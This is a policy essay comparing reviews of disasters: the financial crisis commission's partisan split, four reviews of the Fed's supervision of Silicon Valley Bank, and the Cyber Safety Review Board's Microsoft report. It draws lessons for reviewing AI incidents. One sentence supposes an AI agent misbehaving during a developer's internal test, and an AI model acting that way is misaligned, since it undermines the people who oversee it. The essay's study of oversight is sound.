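Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in the Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009. The Democratic leaders of the Senate and House each chose three of its ten members, and the Republican leaders each chose two. The law barred members of Congress and anyone employed by federal, state or local government, including regulators, from serving. The Democrats chose the chair, Phil Angelides, and the Republicans chose the vice chair, Bill Thomas.

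Congress gave the commission 22 topics to investigate, including fraud, credit ratings, monetary policy, pay and short-selling. The commission also had to explain the collapse of every major financial institution that had failed or would probably have failed without exceptional government help.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could compel testimony and documents only if the chair and vice chair agreed or if a majority including at least one Republican appointee voted for it. Most companies and people cooperated voluntarily, according to its *Work of the Commission*. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses, held 19 days of public hearings and reviewed millions of pages.

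The commission's statute also required it to refer possible lawbreakers to prosecutors, and it made referrals. This gave bankers a reason to volunteer little. The Columbia board had reduced this problem by leaving it to others to assign blame.

The rule on subpoenas forced the two sides to work together while they gathered evidence, but no such rule applied to the conclusions. In January 2011 the six Democratic appointees adopted the report without the support of the four Republican appointees, who published two dissents in it, as the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank, recounts.

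### Three explanations of one crisis

The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Financial firms had borrowed too much and managed their risks badly, and regulators had let them. The majority's "prime example" of this failure, quoted in ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*, was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending "and it did not". In the majority's view, regulators often had the powers they needed. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the majority wrote that they lacked "the political will" to use those powers and the fortitude to challenge the institutions they oversaw.

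In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of the Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, replied that the majority had listed nearly everything that went wrong without saying what mattered. They named ten essential causes. In their account, the crisis began when cheap money flowed into the United States and Europe from China and the oil producers. Investors put it into risky assets, above all bad mortgages, which rating agencies wrongly rated as safe. Large firms made the same bet on housing while holding too little capital, and they failed together when house prices fell.

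The three blamed reckless lending by Countrywide, a mortgage company, and the failure of AIG, an insurer, partly on ineffective regulation and supervision. But they thought it too simple to blame the crisis on either too little regulation or too much. Britain, Spain and Australia also had housing bubbles, despite very different mortgage systems, and large banks failed in European countries with stricter rules than America's. They questioned whether the deregulatory beliefs of Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's former chairman, could explain the American failures, since those beliefs would not explain Europe's.

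The fourth Republican appointee, Peter Wallison, dissented alone. He blamed government intervention in the housing market, mainly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages. He considered weak supervision of private banks secondary. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he complained that the commission had produced "only" a narrative and never identified a cause.

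Comparing countries is about as close as anyone could get to the foam test, and it weakens both of the simpler accounts. Neither American housing policy nor the Federal Reserve's failure to regulate American mortgages can explain a bubble in Spain. But the comparison does not refute the majority's claim that better regulation would have prevented the crisis in the United States. Some of the foreign losses also originated in the United States, since several German banks had invested in American housing, as the three dissenters themselves mention.

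The two sides agreed on a good deal despite their split vote. The three dissenters praised the staff's investigation and said it had shaped their thinking. PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground* pointed out that both sides faulted mortgage lenders and the bundling of mortgages into securities. The majority reported that 68% of one type of adjustable-rate loan made by Countrywide and Washington Mutual in 2005 required few or no documents. The two sides disagreed mainly about which causes were essential and what would have prevented the crisis.

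### Why one body agreed and the other did not

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission probably split along party lines because of how its members were appointed. If six of the ten commissioners had backed the report for reasons unrelated to party, the chance that those six would be exactly the Democratic appointees was 1 in 210. The commissioners may all have voted in good faith. Party leaders pick people whose views they know, and people who have thought about financial regulation for decades usually have firm views on whether there is enough of it. The Columbia board's members were mostly safety officials, engineers and scientists, and no party leader had chosen them. The main volume of their report contains no dissent, although the board's charter allowed dissents.

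But the four Republican appointees also disagreed with each other, and three of them rejected the theory that too much government had caused the crisis. Politicians can also agree across party lines. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent over two years on the same crisis, with 150 interviews and more than 50 million pages of documents, and senators of both parties signed joint findings. Bean (2016), who worked on that inquiry and so may be inclined to favor it, calls it the only bipartisan American analysis of the crisis.

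The breadth of the question must have made things worse. With 22 topics, commissioners could agree on most of the facts and still put different causes first. They mostly agreed on narrow questions, such as whether mortgage lenders had behaved badly. The Columbia board's question also became very broad, covering NASA's budgets, its history and two branches of government, but the board worked outwards from the hole in the wing. Each broader cause had to help explain why NASA kept flying with loose foam, or why nobody photographed the damage.

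Physical evidence settled what had destroyed the shuttle, and anyone who wanted to defend NASA's managers had to start from there. It could not prove the board's claims about NASA's culture. The crisis commission could not test what stricter mortgage rules would have done in 2005. That alone does not explain why the commission split, since the Senate's findings show that people can agree without an experiment. The lack of a test left room for disagreement, and the way Congress had chosen the commissioners probably determined how they divided. AI incidents fall between these two cases. Investigators may be able to rerun the model, but that will not settle whether a commercial deadline or a weak regulator was more to blame.

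Congress could have required at least one Republican appointee's vote to approve the report, as it did for subpoenas. That might have produced a shorter report that both sides accepted, or no report at all. Voting on the facts separately from the explanation would be less risky, and it would keep a dispute about causes from casting doubt on everything else. The NTSB similarly publishes its factual docket before its members vote on the probable cause.

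Dissents are worth having. The comparison with other countries was the best challenge to the majority's account, and a commission that insisted on unanimity might have dropped it. But Hennessey and colleagues complained that six commissioners had recently limited the length of their dissent, so several important topics got only a brief mention. Any limit should be set before anyone knows who will dissent, so that the majority can't use it to shorten objections to its own report.

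### What a temporary body gains and costs

Reviewers appointed after a disaster have no earlier oversight of their own to defend. The crisis commission could say that the Federal Reserve had failed. The Federal Reserve found this harder to say when it reviewed its own supervision after the bank failures of 2023. The Columbia board could criticise Congress and the White House as well as NASA. This advantage depends on who is appointed. One voting member of the Columbia board ran a NASA research centre, and the board needed outsiders partly to balance members with such ties.

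A review body created after a disaster needs time to get started. Because of NASA's plan, the Columbia board held its first official meeting the day after the accident, but it spent over two weeks negotiating its charter and did not have all its members until March 5. The crisis commission was far slower. Congress created it eight months after the panic of September 2008 and took another eight weeks to appoint the members, whose names came out on July 15, 2009, according to the St. Louis Fed. The commission reported on January 27, 2011, six weeks after its legal deadline. By then Congress had passed its main reform of financial regulation, the Dodd-Frank Act.

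Delay also puts evidence at risk. On the day of the Columbia accident, NASA locked the doors of Mission Control, copied the flight data and took statements from the staff. This helped the board, though it had to rely on the agency it was investigating to do it properly. The crisis commission's members were appointed ten months after the panic. They depended on whatever records banks and regulators had kept, and on what people could remember, or chose to remember, about decisions made years earlier.

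Reviewers appointed after a disaster disband once they have reported. By law, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission closed 60 days after its report. Its mandate called for findings on causes but not recommendations, so there was little for anyone to follow up. When a House committee held a hearing on the report, members of the commission's majority and its dissenters submitted separate statements.

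The Columbia board made 29 recommendations, and O'Keefe officially accepted the report, according to Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released*. The board knew that acceptance might not last, because NASA had made many of the changes that the Challenger commission asked for, and later managers had undone them. A permanent watchdog might have noticed, but that would not have been enough. In 1999 an independent team had warned NASA against treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle, and NASA kept treating it as one.

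The board therefore made 15 of its recommendations conditions for flying the shuttle again, which gave NASA a strong reason to carry them out. A separate Return to Flight Task Group took over the follow-up. Most of the 15 concerned the foam, the heat shield and better cameras. The board set a weaker condition for the reorganisation of safety, which it expected people inside NASA to resist. NASA had to prepare a detailed plan before the next flight and then report to Congress every year on how it was carrying out the plan.

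## The Federal Reserve's reviews of Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) when the bank failed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Fed published a review of its own supervision. The Fed's inspector general and Congress's audit office followed with their own reviews, and in 2026 the Fed hired a consulting firm to carry out a fourth. All four sets of reviewers concluded that the supervisors had acted too slowly. They disagreed about why, and the explanations in the first and fourth reviews each suited the official who had ordered the review.

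### How the bank failed

SVB served technology start-ups and their venture capital investors. These customers deposited so much money during the technology boom that the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Fed raised interest rates in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities and a plan to raise $2 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave. They tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, almost a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion followed on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. The failure cost the national deposit insurance fund about $16 billion, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023)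 by the Fed's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

Supervisors had foreseen much of this. The Fed's regional bank in San Francisco supervised SVB together with the state, and in March 2019 their examiners wrote that the bank's funding was concentrated and could quickly become volatile. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are problems that examiners had told it to fix. That was about three times as many as its peers had, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Yet supervisors did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. Like its managers, they seem to have assumed that depositors would stay out of loyalty.

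### The Fed reviews itself

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, asked for a review three days after Silicon Valley Bank closed. Fed employees who had not directly supervised the bank wrote it in under seven weeks. They could read the whole supervisory record and internal messages, and interview Fed staff, according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the report. The Fed also published a large set of supervisory documents that it normally keeps confidential, so outsiders could check many of the findings.

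The arrangement had obvious weaknesses. The writers had no part in supervising SVB, but they were judging colleagues on behalf of the official in charge of supervision. The other members of the Fed's governing board did not review the report before it came out. Michelle Bowman, one of those members, complained that June that the report was "the product of one board member", according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*. The review covered events only up to March 8, 2023, which left out the bank's closure and the emergency measures that followed. The writers also cautioned in the preface that they had the benefit of hindsight and that more time might have led them to different conclusions.

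Even so, Barr and the staff criticized the Fed. The first of the four conclusions in the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* was that SVB's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. The next two were that Fed supervisors had been slow to see the problems and slow to act once they did. Blockworks quoted Barr as writing that the supervision of SVB "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". The staff also described a culture in which supervisors were unwilling to be hard on a bank's management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023).

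People still argue about the fourth conclusion of Barr's review, that the Fed's 2019 "tailoring rule" and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. The rule came after Congress in 2018 eased some of the rules it had imposed on banks after the financial crisis, and it loosened requirements for banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, led the Fed's work on the rule and also wanted to change how supervisors behaved. According to the review, staff felt they needed more evidence than before to criticise a bank, which caused delays and sometimes led them to do nothing. Senators later quoted these passages in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

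Barr's review conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented SVB's failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepted the review's findings about managers and supervisors but rejected those about deregulation, arguing that the old rules would not have stopped the collapse. That goes further than Barr's claim, which was about how quickly supervisors acted as well as about the rules.

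There was less evidence that supervisors' behaviour had changed than that they had made mistakes. The pseudonymous author bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about this change the most interesting in the review and also the most nebulous. A rating that stayed too high leaves a dated record, but reviewers have to reconstruct a change in examiners' willingness to challenge banks from what people say about it afterwards. The conclusion that behaviour had changed also placed part of the responsibility on Barr's predecessor.

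### The inspector general and Congress's auditors

US law requires a second review whenever a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must find out why the loss happened, review the agency's supervision and make any needed recommendations. An inspector general investigates an agency from inside it but does not answer to the staff under review. The Fed's inspector general published the review of SVB in September 2023, more than four months after learning of the loss.

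The review set out three failures of supervision:

- The team for regional banks did not change its approach as SVB grew larger and more complex.
- The Fed handled SVB's move to the team for large banks badly. It was slow to staff the new team, and the two teams did not work together well.
- Examiners should have looked much harder at what rising interest rates would do to the bank's bonds.

The inspector general gave four reasons for the first failure: the looser framework that followed the 2018 law and the 2019 rule, too few examiners and hours, a lack of experience with large and complex banks, and a pause in examinations during the Covid-19 pandemic. These include deregulation but not the new supervisory attitude that Barr blamed on the Quarles years.

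The law firm Davis Polk (2023) noticed the discrepancy and suggested that it arose because the inspector general was more independent of the supervisory staff and had more time. The firm advises large banks, which would rather supervisors not become more aggressive, so it had a reason to prefer the inspector general's version. Its explanation is still sensible, because the inspector general had less at stake in the question of which vice chair had set the wrong tone.

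The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review of SVB and another failed bank in March 2024. The review's title called for "more timely escalation of supervisory action". Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised the three reviews in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). All three found weak supervision and poor management, but only the first two explicitly listed deregulation as a cause.

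| Review | The bank's managers | The Fed's supervisors | Earlier deregulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr, April 2023 | Failed to manage their risks | Were slow to see the problems and slow to act | Lowered standards and, with a change in policy, made supervisors less assertive |
| Inspector general, September 2023 | Pursued growth without proper controls and dropped their protection against rising rates | Did not adapt as the bank grew, botched the change of teams and neglected interest rate risk | One of four reasons why supervision did not keep up |
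| GAO, March 2024 | Managed the bank badly | Should have escalated sooner | Not explicitly listed as a cause |

### Bowman hires an outsider

Bowman continued her criticism in October 2023, when she correctly said that the Fed's internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions" and asked for an independent one. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023), she also acknowledged the main difficulty, that an outsider normally can't see the full supervisory record or interview staff at length. An outside firm working for the Fed could in principle have both independence and access.

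President Trump chose Bowman to succeed Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, and she promised at her Senate confirmation hearing to commission the review. The Fed hired Starling, a firm founded in 2014 that applies behavioural science to risk management and sells software for it. On its web page, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Fed described the first review as internal, hurried and limited in scope. It said that the new one was "not about assigning blame" and that the passage of time would make it more objective. According to the page, the Fed's supervision division initiated the new review. Starling was to examine that division's work, and the inspector general had addressed all seven recommendations to it in 2023.

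Bowman reached a view before Starling had completed its review. On March 20, 2026, she told Fox Business that SVB was "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" and announced that the Fed had just hired an external reviewer (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). She had also said that the Fed was "distracted" by issues at SVB that had little to do with its financial risks. Dennis Kelleher, who runs Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said that her speeches had already revealed what the report would conclude (American Banker, June, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

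Democratic senators made three charges against the review. The first was about Bowman, who had voted for the tailoring rule in 2019 as a member of the Fed's board. In February, Warren, Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal asked whether she had withdrawn from choosing the firm. They said she had not answered their questions by June.

Starling also had ties to Quarles, who had designed the rule. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Warren and Blumenthal pointed out that Quarles had chaired a Starling report on bank supervision that April and had taken part in other Starling publications and events. They thought it highly unlikely that the firm would blame policies that Quarles had designed and its client had voted for. They also asked whether Starling hoped to sell the Fed software. The senators wrote that it was unclear whether Quarles had any role in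 the SVB review, and they did not show that he had one.

In July Warren also alleged waste and asked the Fed's inspector general to investigate. Three reviews already existed, and Starling had reportedly asked for two extensions, the second to January 2027. The firm also reportedly wanted the Fed to help with its legal costs if Congress questioned Starling about the report.

Stephen Scott, Starling's founder, told American Banker that the firm's focus was "on facts, not politics, and on problems, not people". He considered the finding that SVB had poor governance and weak supervision about as useful as learning that a patient had died of insufficient health. He also said that the firm had interviewed several of SVB's independent directors, whose accounts the earlier reviews lacked. The interviews are a decent answer to the charge of waste, because the three earlier reviews disagree about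 causes and a fourth can be worthwhile if it produces new evidence.

### What Starling found

Bowman presented Starling's first results in London on September 18 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). She said staff "knew, or should have known" about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the failure, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to take action that might prove wrong, and nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. Starling attributed the bank's failure to losses on securities that exceeded its capital, depositors who were likely to run, and poor preparation for emergency borrowing from the Fed, according to *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026).

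Starling also rejected Barr's fourth conclusion. It found that neither the tailoring policy nor any instructions from Quarles had caused the delays. Bowman added that Quarles had stepped down as vice chair in October 2021, before SVB's problems became most apparent.

The date does not settle much, because a rule stays in force after its author leaves, and the habits staff learned under it can persist too. Barr's claim was about how staff behaved when they found problems, and they could still have behaved that way in 2022. Starling's dates are also convenient for Bowman, because if the trouble began in March 2022, most of the lost year fell after Barr took over that July.

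The first and fourth reviews describe the supervisors similarly. Barr's staff found that supervisors gathered more evidence than in the past before acting. Starling found that they were afraid to act unless they were certain, but called this culture "long-standing". The disagreement is therefore largely about when the caution began. Someone could test this by checking whether examiners took longer to escalate similar problems at similar banks after 2018, which would fit Barr's account, or had always been slow, which would fit Starling's.

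Starling may have made such a comparison, but the Fed did not release the firm's full report in September. Erich Hoefer, Starling's co-founder, said the firm could not share the document "unless and until authorized by our client". Bowman announced mainly an assessment of the three earlier government reviews, with new insights left for later, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). Warren called the report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". She later asked the Fed who had let some outside experts see the report early and how the Fed had picked them, according to Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*.

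The Fed has acted on the findings anyway. Examination teams must now report every month to the heads of supervision on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. Bowman, who had called for new reporting practices, said the results supported her (Campbell, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, 2026). She had already cut the supervision division by about 30%. In testimony published on November 30, she cited the review again while describing her restructuring of supervision (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026).

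### Do self-reviews always exonerate?

The Barr review shows that an overseer can criticize itself. Within seven weeks of the bank's failure, the Fed admitted that its supervisors had missed risks and acted too slowly, and it published many of the supporting documents. Later reviewers with different interests reached the same conclusion. Starling's finding that staff knew or should have known by March 2022 is harsher in tone but similar in substance.

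Barr's review covered events up to two days before the bank closed, including his own eight months in the job, and the inspector general agreed that the tailoring rule had played a part. Both facts count against a sceptical reading of the review. A sceptic would say that Barr risked little by admitting a supervisory failure that everybody could see, since he was new and much of the blame fell on other people, and that the part about Quarles fits the usual pattern of a new manager blaming the old one.

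The more telling criticism came from Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. He told American Banker that the Barr review, despite its promise to be "unflinching", never mentioned that SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which was supervising SVB. The Fed admitted that its staff were slow and timid, but left out a fact that raised the question of whether they were compromised. Becker's seat may have had no effect on the supervision, but readers would want to know about it, and the review should have said whether anyone had looked into it.

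### Does hiring an outsider solve the problem?

Klein praised Bowman for seeking an outside review. Graham Steele, a Treasury official under President Biden, told American Banker that the causes of the bank's failure had been reasonably clear for years and that the most charitable interpretation of the new review was "whitewashing". Both have a point, because the first review had gaps that an outsider could fill, but Bowman, who hired this outsider, had voted for one of the suspected causes.

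Because of Bowman's stake, readers need to see the evidence before they accept Starling's findings, especially the one that clears the tailoring rule. The findings may be true, but the Fed has not released the evidence. Barr also had a stake, but he published the internal review along with many of the underlying documents, which made it easier to check in this respect than Starling's independent review.

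Starling also had less access than an outside reviewer would need. It could not compel testimony, and several former Fed employees declined to speak to it. Although it was working for the Fed, it reportedly struggled to get documents. Barr's staff had the full record and could interview the Fed's own employees.

An overseer can settle some of this by contract before the work starts, by promising to publish the reviewer's whole report, with marked redactions only for real secrets, and to let the reviewer announce the findings. Someone with no past decisions at stake can choose the firm. If Bowman had left that choice to colleagues who had not voted for the tailoring rule, the senators' first charge would have been much weaker.

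An inspector general's review falls between a self-review and a review by an outside contractor. The size of the loss triggered the inspector general's review of SVB and the law set its questions, so nobody at the Fed had to decide whether it should happen. The inspector general works inside the agency and so starts with much better access than a contractor. The Fed could comment on a draft, but its response is published in an appendix. The inspector general also committed to checking whether the Fed carried out the recommendations, which a contractor can't do once its contract ends.

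The main weakness is that, by law, the Fed's chair chooses the inspector general, so the office is less independent of the Fed's leaders than of the supervisors below them. In July, Warren asked the inspector general to investigate a contract championed by the Fed's vice chair, which is therefore a harder test of the office's independence than the review of SVB was.

A government body that tests AI could have a similar watchdog, with a legal duty to review any serious incident. But the trigger could not be a sum of money. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents in July 2026, so a threshold like the Fed's $50 million would not have led to a review.

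## The US Cyber Safety Review Board: a software review board without legal independence

The United States has tried once to set up an accident board for software. The Cyber Safety Review Board published three reports between 2022 and 2024, and the third was so critical of Microsoft that the company promised to change how it handled security. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed all the board's members, and by late 2026 it had not appointed new ones.

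### What an executive order could not provide

In 2020 Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, partly by planting malicious code in software from the company SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that created a board to review serious cyber incidents. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Executive Order* (2021), an official said the government had modelled the board on the National Transportation Safety Board.

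The resemblance was loose. The board started work in 2022 without its own funding or the power to compel testimony and documents by subpoena, because a president cannot give a new body either, as the news organisation ProPublica pointed out. It had no full-time staff, and its 15 members served unpaid alongside other jobs, eight in government and seven in the private sector. Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, was the vice chair.

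The board sat inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps agencies and companies defend their networks. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told senators that if the National Transportation Safety Board worked the same way, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would be investigating crashes (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

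### The review that never happened

Biden ordered the board to start with SolarWinds and report within 90 days. The homeland security secretary and CISA's director instead assigned it a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, software used by millions of computers, and the board never went back to SolarWinds.

DHS said that the public and private sectors had already studied the SolarWinds attack closely, and that 90 days was "unachievable". The deadline probably was unrealistic, but that was a reason to finish the review late rather than skip it. The existing studies also had a large gap. ProPublica reported that the hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. According to a whistleblower, Microsoft had long known about the flaw and refused to address it, and the company did not dispute this account. The whistleblower was not identified or interviewed for any of the SolarWinds reports.

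Senator Ron Wyden suspected that DHS had skipped the review because it would have exposed "serious negligence by the U.S. government", whose own defences had failed to detect the attack. There is no public proof of this motive, and both officials who chose Log4j took office after the attack came to light, so they had no personal failure to hide. But they ran a department with a stake in the findings and also decided what the board would examine, so outsiders can't tell a sensible choice of priorities from a cover-up.

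GAO, Congress's audit office, at first concluded that the board had not done what the president ordered, and its draft recommended that DHS direct the board to review SolarWinds. DHS objected, and GAO then declared the requirement "fully implemented". In place of the review, GAO accepted the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds once outside the footnotes, and a secret White House review that GAO had not seen, although it had interviewed people who worked on it. GAO's published scorecard marked six of the order's seven requirements for the board as fully complete. Agencies should be able to comment on drafts, but here the comments removed the main criticism, and the public learned why only because reporters asked.

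### Log4j and Lapsus$

In its Log4j report of July 2022, the board found that the flaw had not led to any significant attacks on critical infrastructure, and it made 19 recommendations to companies, government bodies, and the volunteers and firms that write open-source software. The board later called its own review "a successful proof of concept" (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2023). Some outsiders liked it too, including Wheeler, who called the report "clear and helpful" in *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* but thought other incidents mattered more.

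The second review covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large companies using simple tricks. The board recommended login methods that are less vulnerable to trickery and better security at phone companies. Silvers credited the first two reports with prompting government changes, including new federal rules on cellphones. But John Miller, who represented technology companies at the Senate hearing, said the Lapsus$ report mostly repeated other people's recommendations. Jeff Greene, who led the drafting of Biden's order and later served on the board, thinks Lapsus$ was a poor choice of subject. He argues in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) that the board should investigate specific incidents, where it can question the people involved, and leave general threats to others.

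Neither review required the board to judge a powerful company or a government department. The third did.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

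When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital token that proves who they are and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of these keys, so they could make their own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had not done so. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, tokens signed with it also worked for government and business accounts.

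The board decided that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives several grounds for this:

- Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not finished building a system to replace them automatically.
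- It did not detect the intrusion. State Department staff did, using detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence.
- Other big cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.
- Microsoft left an inaccurate account of the incident on its website for six months.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the results of its own technical investigation. It wrote that the key had most probably leaked in a "crash dump", a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key. It admitted the inaccuracy to the board in November but did not tell the public, and it considered the errors "not material". The board kept asking, and Microsoft posted a correction on March 12, 2024, as the review was ending. Without outside reviewers, customers might have kept believing that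 Microsoft had found the cause and fixed it.

Microsoft promised to carry out every recommendation the board made to it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that when security conflicted with another priority, they should "Do Security". Rob Joyce, a board member, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to improve its foundations (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The board did not last long enough to check the results of these promises and early efforts. It had asked CISA to verify every year which safeguards the big cloud companies were using, and to publish the findings.

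Wyden thought an earlier review of SolarWinds might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. DHS replied that the two attacks were quite different, which is true of the technical flaws. But the board's main finding in 2024 was about Microsoft's culture, and a review of SolarWinds that interviewed the whistleblower could have reached a similar finding in 2022. It is unclear whether Microsoft would then have retired the old key in time.

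### Reviewing without a subpoena

The board's experience with Microsoft is the best evidence for voluntary review. The board could not compel the company to tell it anything, but it reported "full cooperation" and believed that the company had answered every question as well as it could.

Microsoft was an unusual case, though, because others held much of the evidence. The State Department had its own logs, the FBI had a copy of a server the hackers had rented, and the security firm Wiz had worked out that the stolen key gave access to more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. The board spoke to 20 organisations. A company has less to gain from silence when investigators can learn much of what happened from others, but an AI developer whose agent misbehaves during an internal test may hold the only transcript.

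Microsoft cooperated with the board but did not answer every question. When the board asked in writing about its plans to correct the blog post, Microsoft replied that explaining them would reveal privileged legal advice.

A subpoena would not normally have overridden that privilege. Nor would it have revealed how the hackers stole the key, because Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and lacked the logs to find out. A rule on what records to keep would have been more useful here than a power to demand them, and the board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to customers' data for at least six months. AI transcripts need a similar rule for the same reason.

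Supporters of voluntary review also worry that compulsion would damage trust. Miller told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that subpoenas would make CISA an adversary of the companies it is supposed to help. He wanted to wait for new rules on compulsory incident reporting, which might supply the information anyway. Silvers defended the volunteer board as cheaper and quicker than a new agency, which would also compete for scarce experts.

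Wheeler replied that a lawyer had told her to "shut up" while she was trying to deal with an incident, and that the real answers tend to be about three layers below what companies volunteer. Trey Herr, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, compared an incident report to the label on a folder and an investigation to the papers inside. Greene wants the board to have limited powers of compulsion, partly because companies would be less likely to refuse if they knew it had them. Their case seems stronger, because Microsoft's cooperation does not show what the next company would do, and its president, Brad Smith, warned that others might be less forthcoming.

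DHS had proposed a compromise in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023). The board would first have to ask for evidence, and anything a company handed over on request would be protected, meaning that it largely could not be used in lawsuits or regulatory action. If the response fell short, the board's government members could vote for a subpoena. Evidence obtained by subpoena would not be protected, so companies would have a reason to cooperate early. The draft also exempted government bodies from subpoenas, so the board could have compelled Microsoft to testify about SolarWinds but not the agencies that failed to notice the attack. The draft had no sponsor in Congress when ProPublica reported on it in 2024.

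### Competitors as reviewers

Security experts tend to work for companies that compete with the company that has just had an incident. DHS required board members to step aside if a review examined their employer's products or a competitor's. Three of the seven private-sector members, including Adkins of Google, withdrew from the Microsoft review. Three officials also withdrew, and their agencies replaced them. DHS would not say why the officials withdrew.

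Smith complained anyway that it was "a mistake" to have competitors on the board. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that outsiders could not see how DHS chose members or decided on recusals, and that a company might not volunteer information to a board of its competitors (MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*). Wheeler supported subpoena power for an independent board but not for this one, because its industry members could have used it against rivals.

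Recusing every competitor from a mixed board leaves the government officials in charge of judging both the company and themselves. Of the 12 people who took part in the Microsoft review, eight were government officials. The board did fault the government, writing that federal security standards did not consistently require good practice with keys, but it criticized Microsoft much more harshly.

Herr suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for those who must withdraw. He thought a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little to be useful. AI has the same problem, since many of the people best able to investigate one leading developer work for another.

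But competitors can give evidence without voting on the findings. The board asked Google, Amazon and Oracle, among others, how they protected their own keys, and their answers helped it show that Microsoft had fallen behind the rest of the industry.

### Dismissed in the middle of a review

The board's fourth review concerned Salt Typhoon, a China-linked hacking group that had broken into American telephone networks. The review ran into trouble early because victims worried that whatever they told CISA while it was helping them would reach the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent months assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that companies were more willing to talk to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than to CISA. He now considers the board's lack of independence, in fact and in appearance, perhaps the biggest mistake in its design, and thinks the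 board should not start a review during an ongoing attack.

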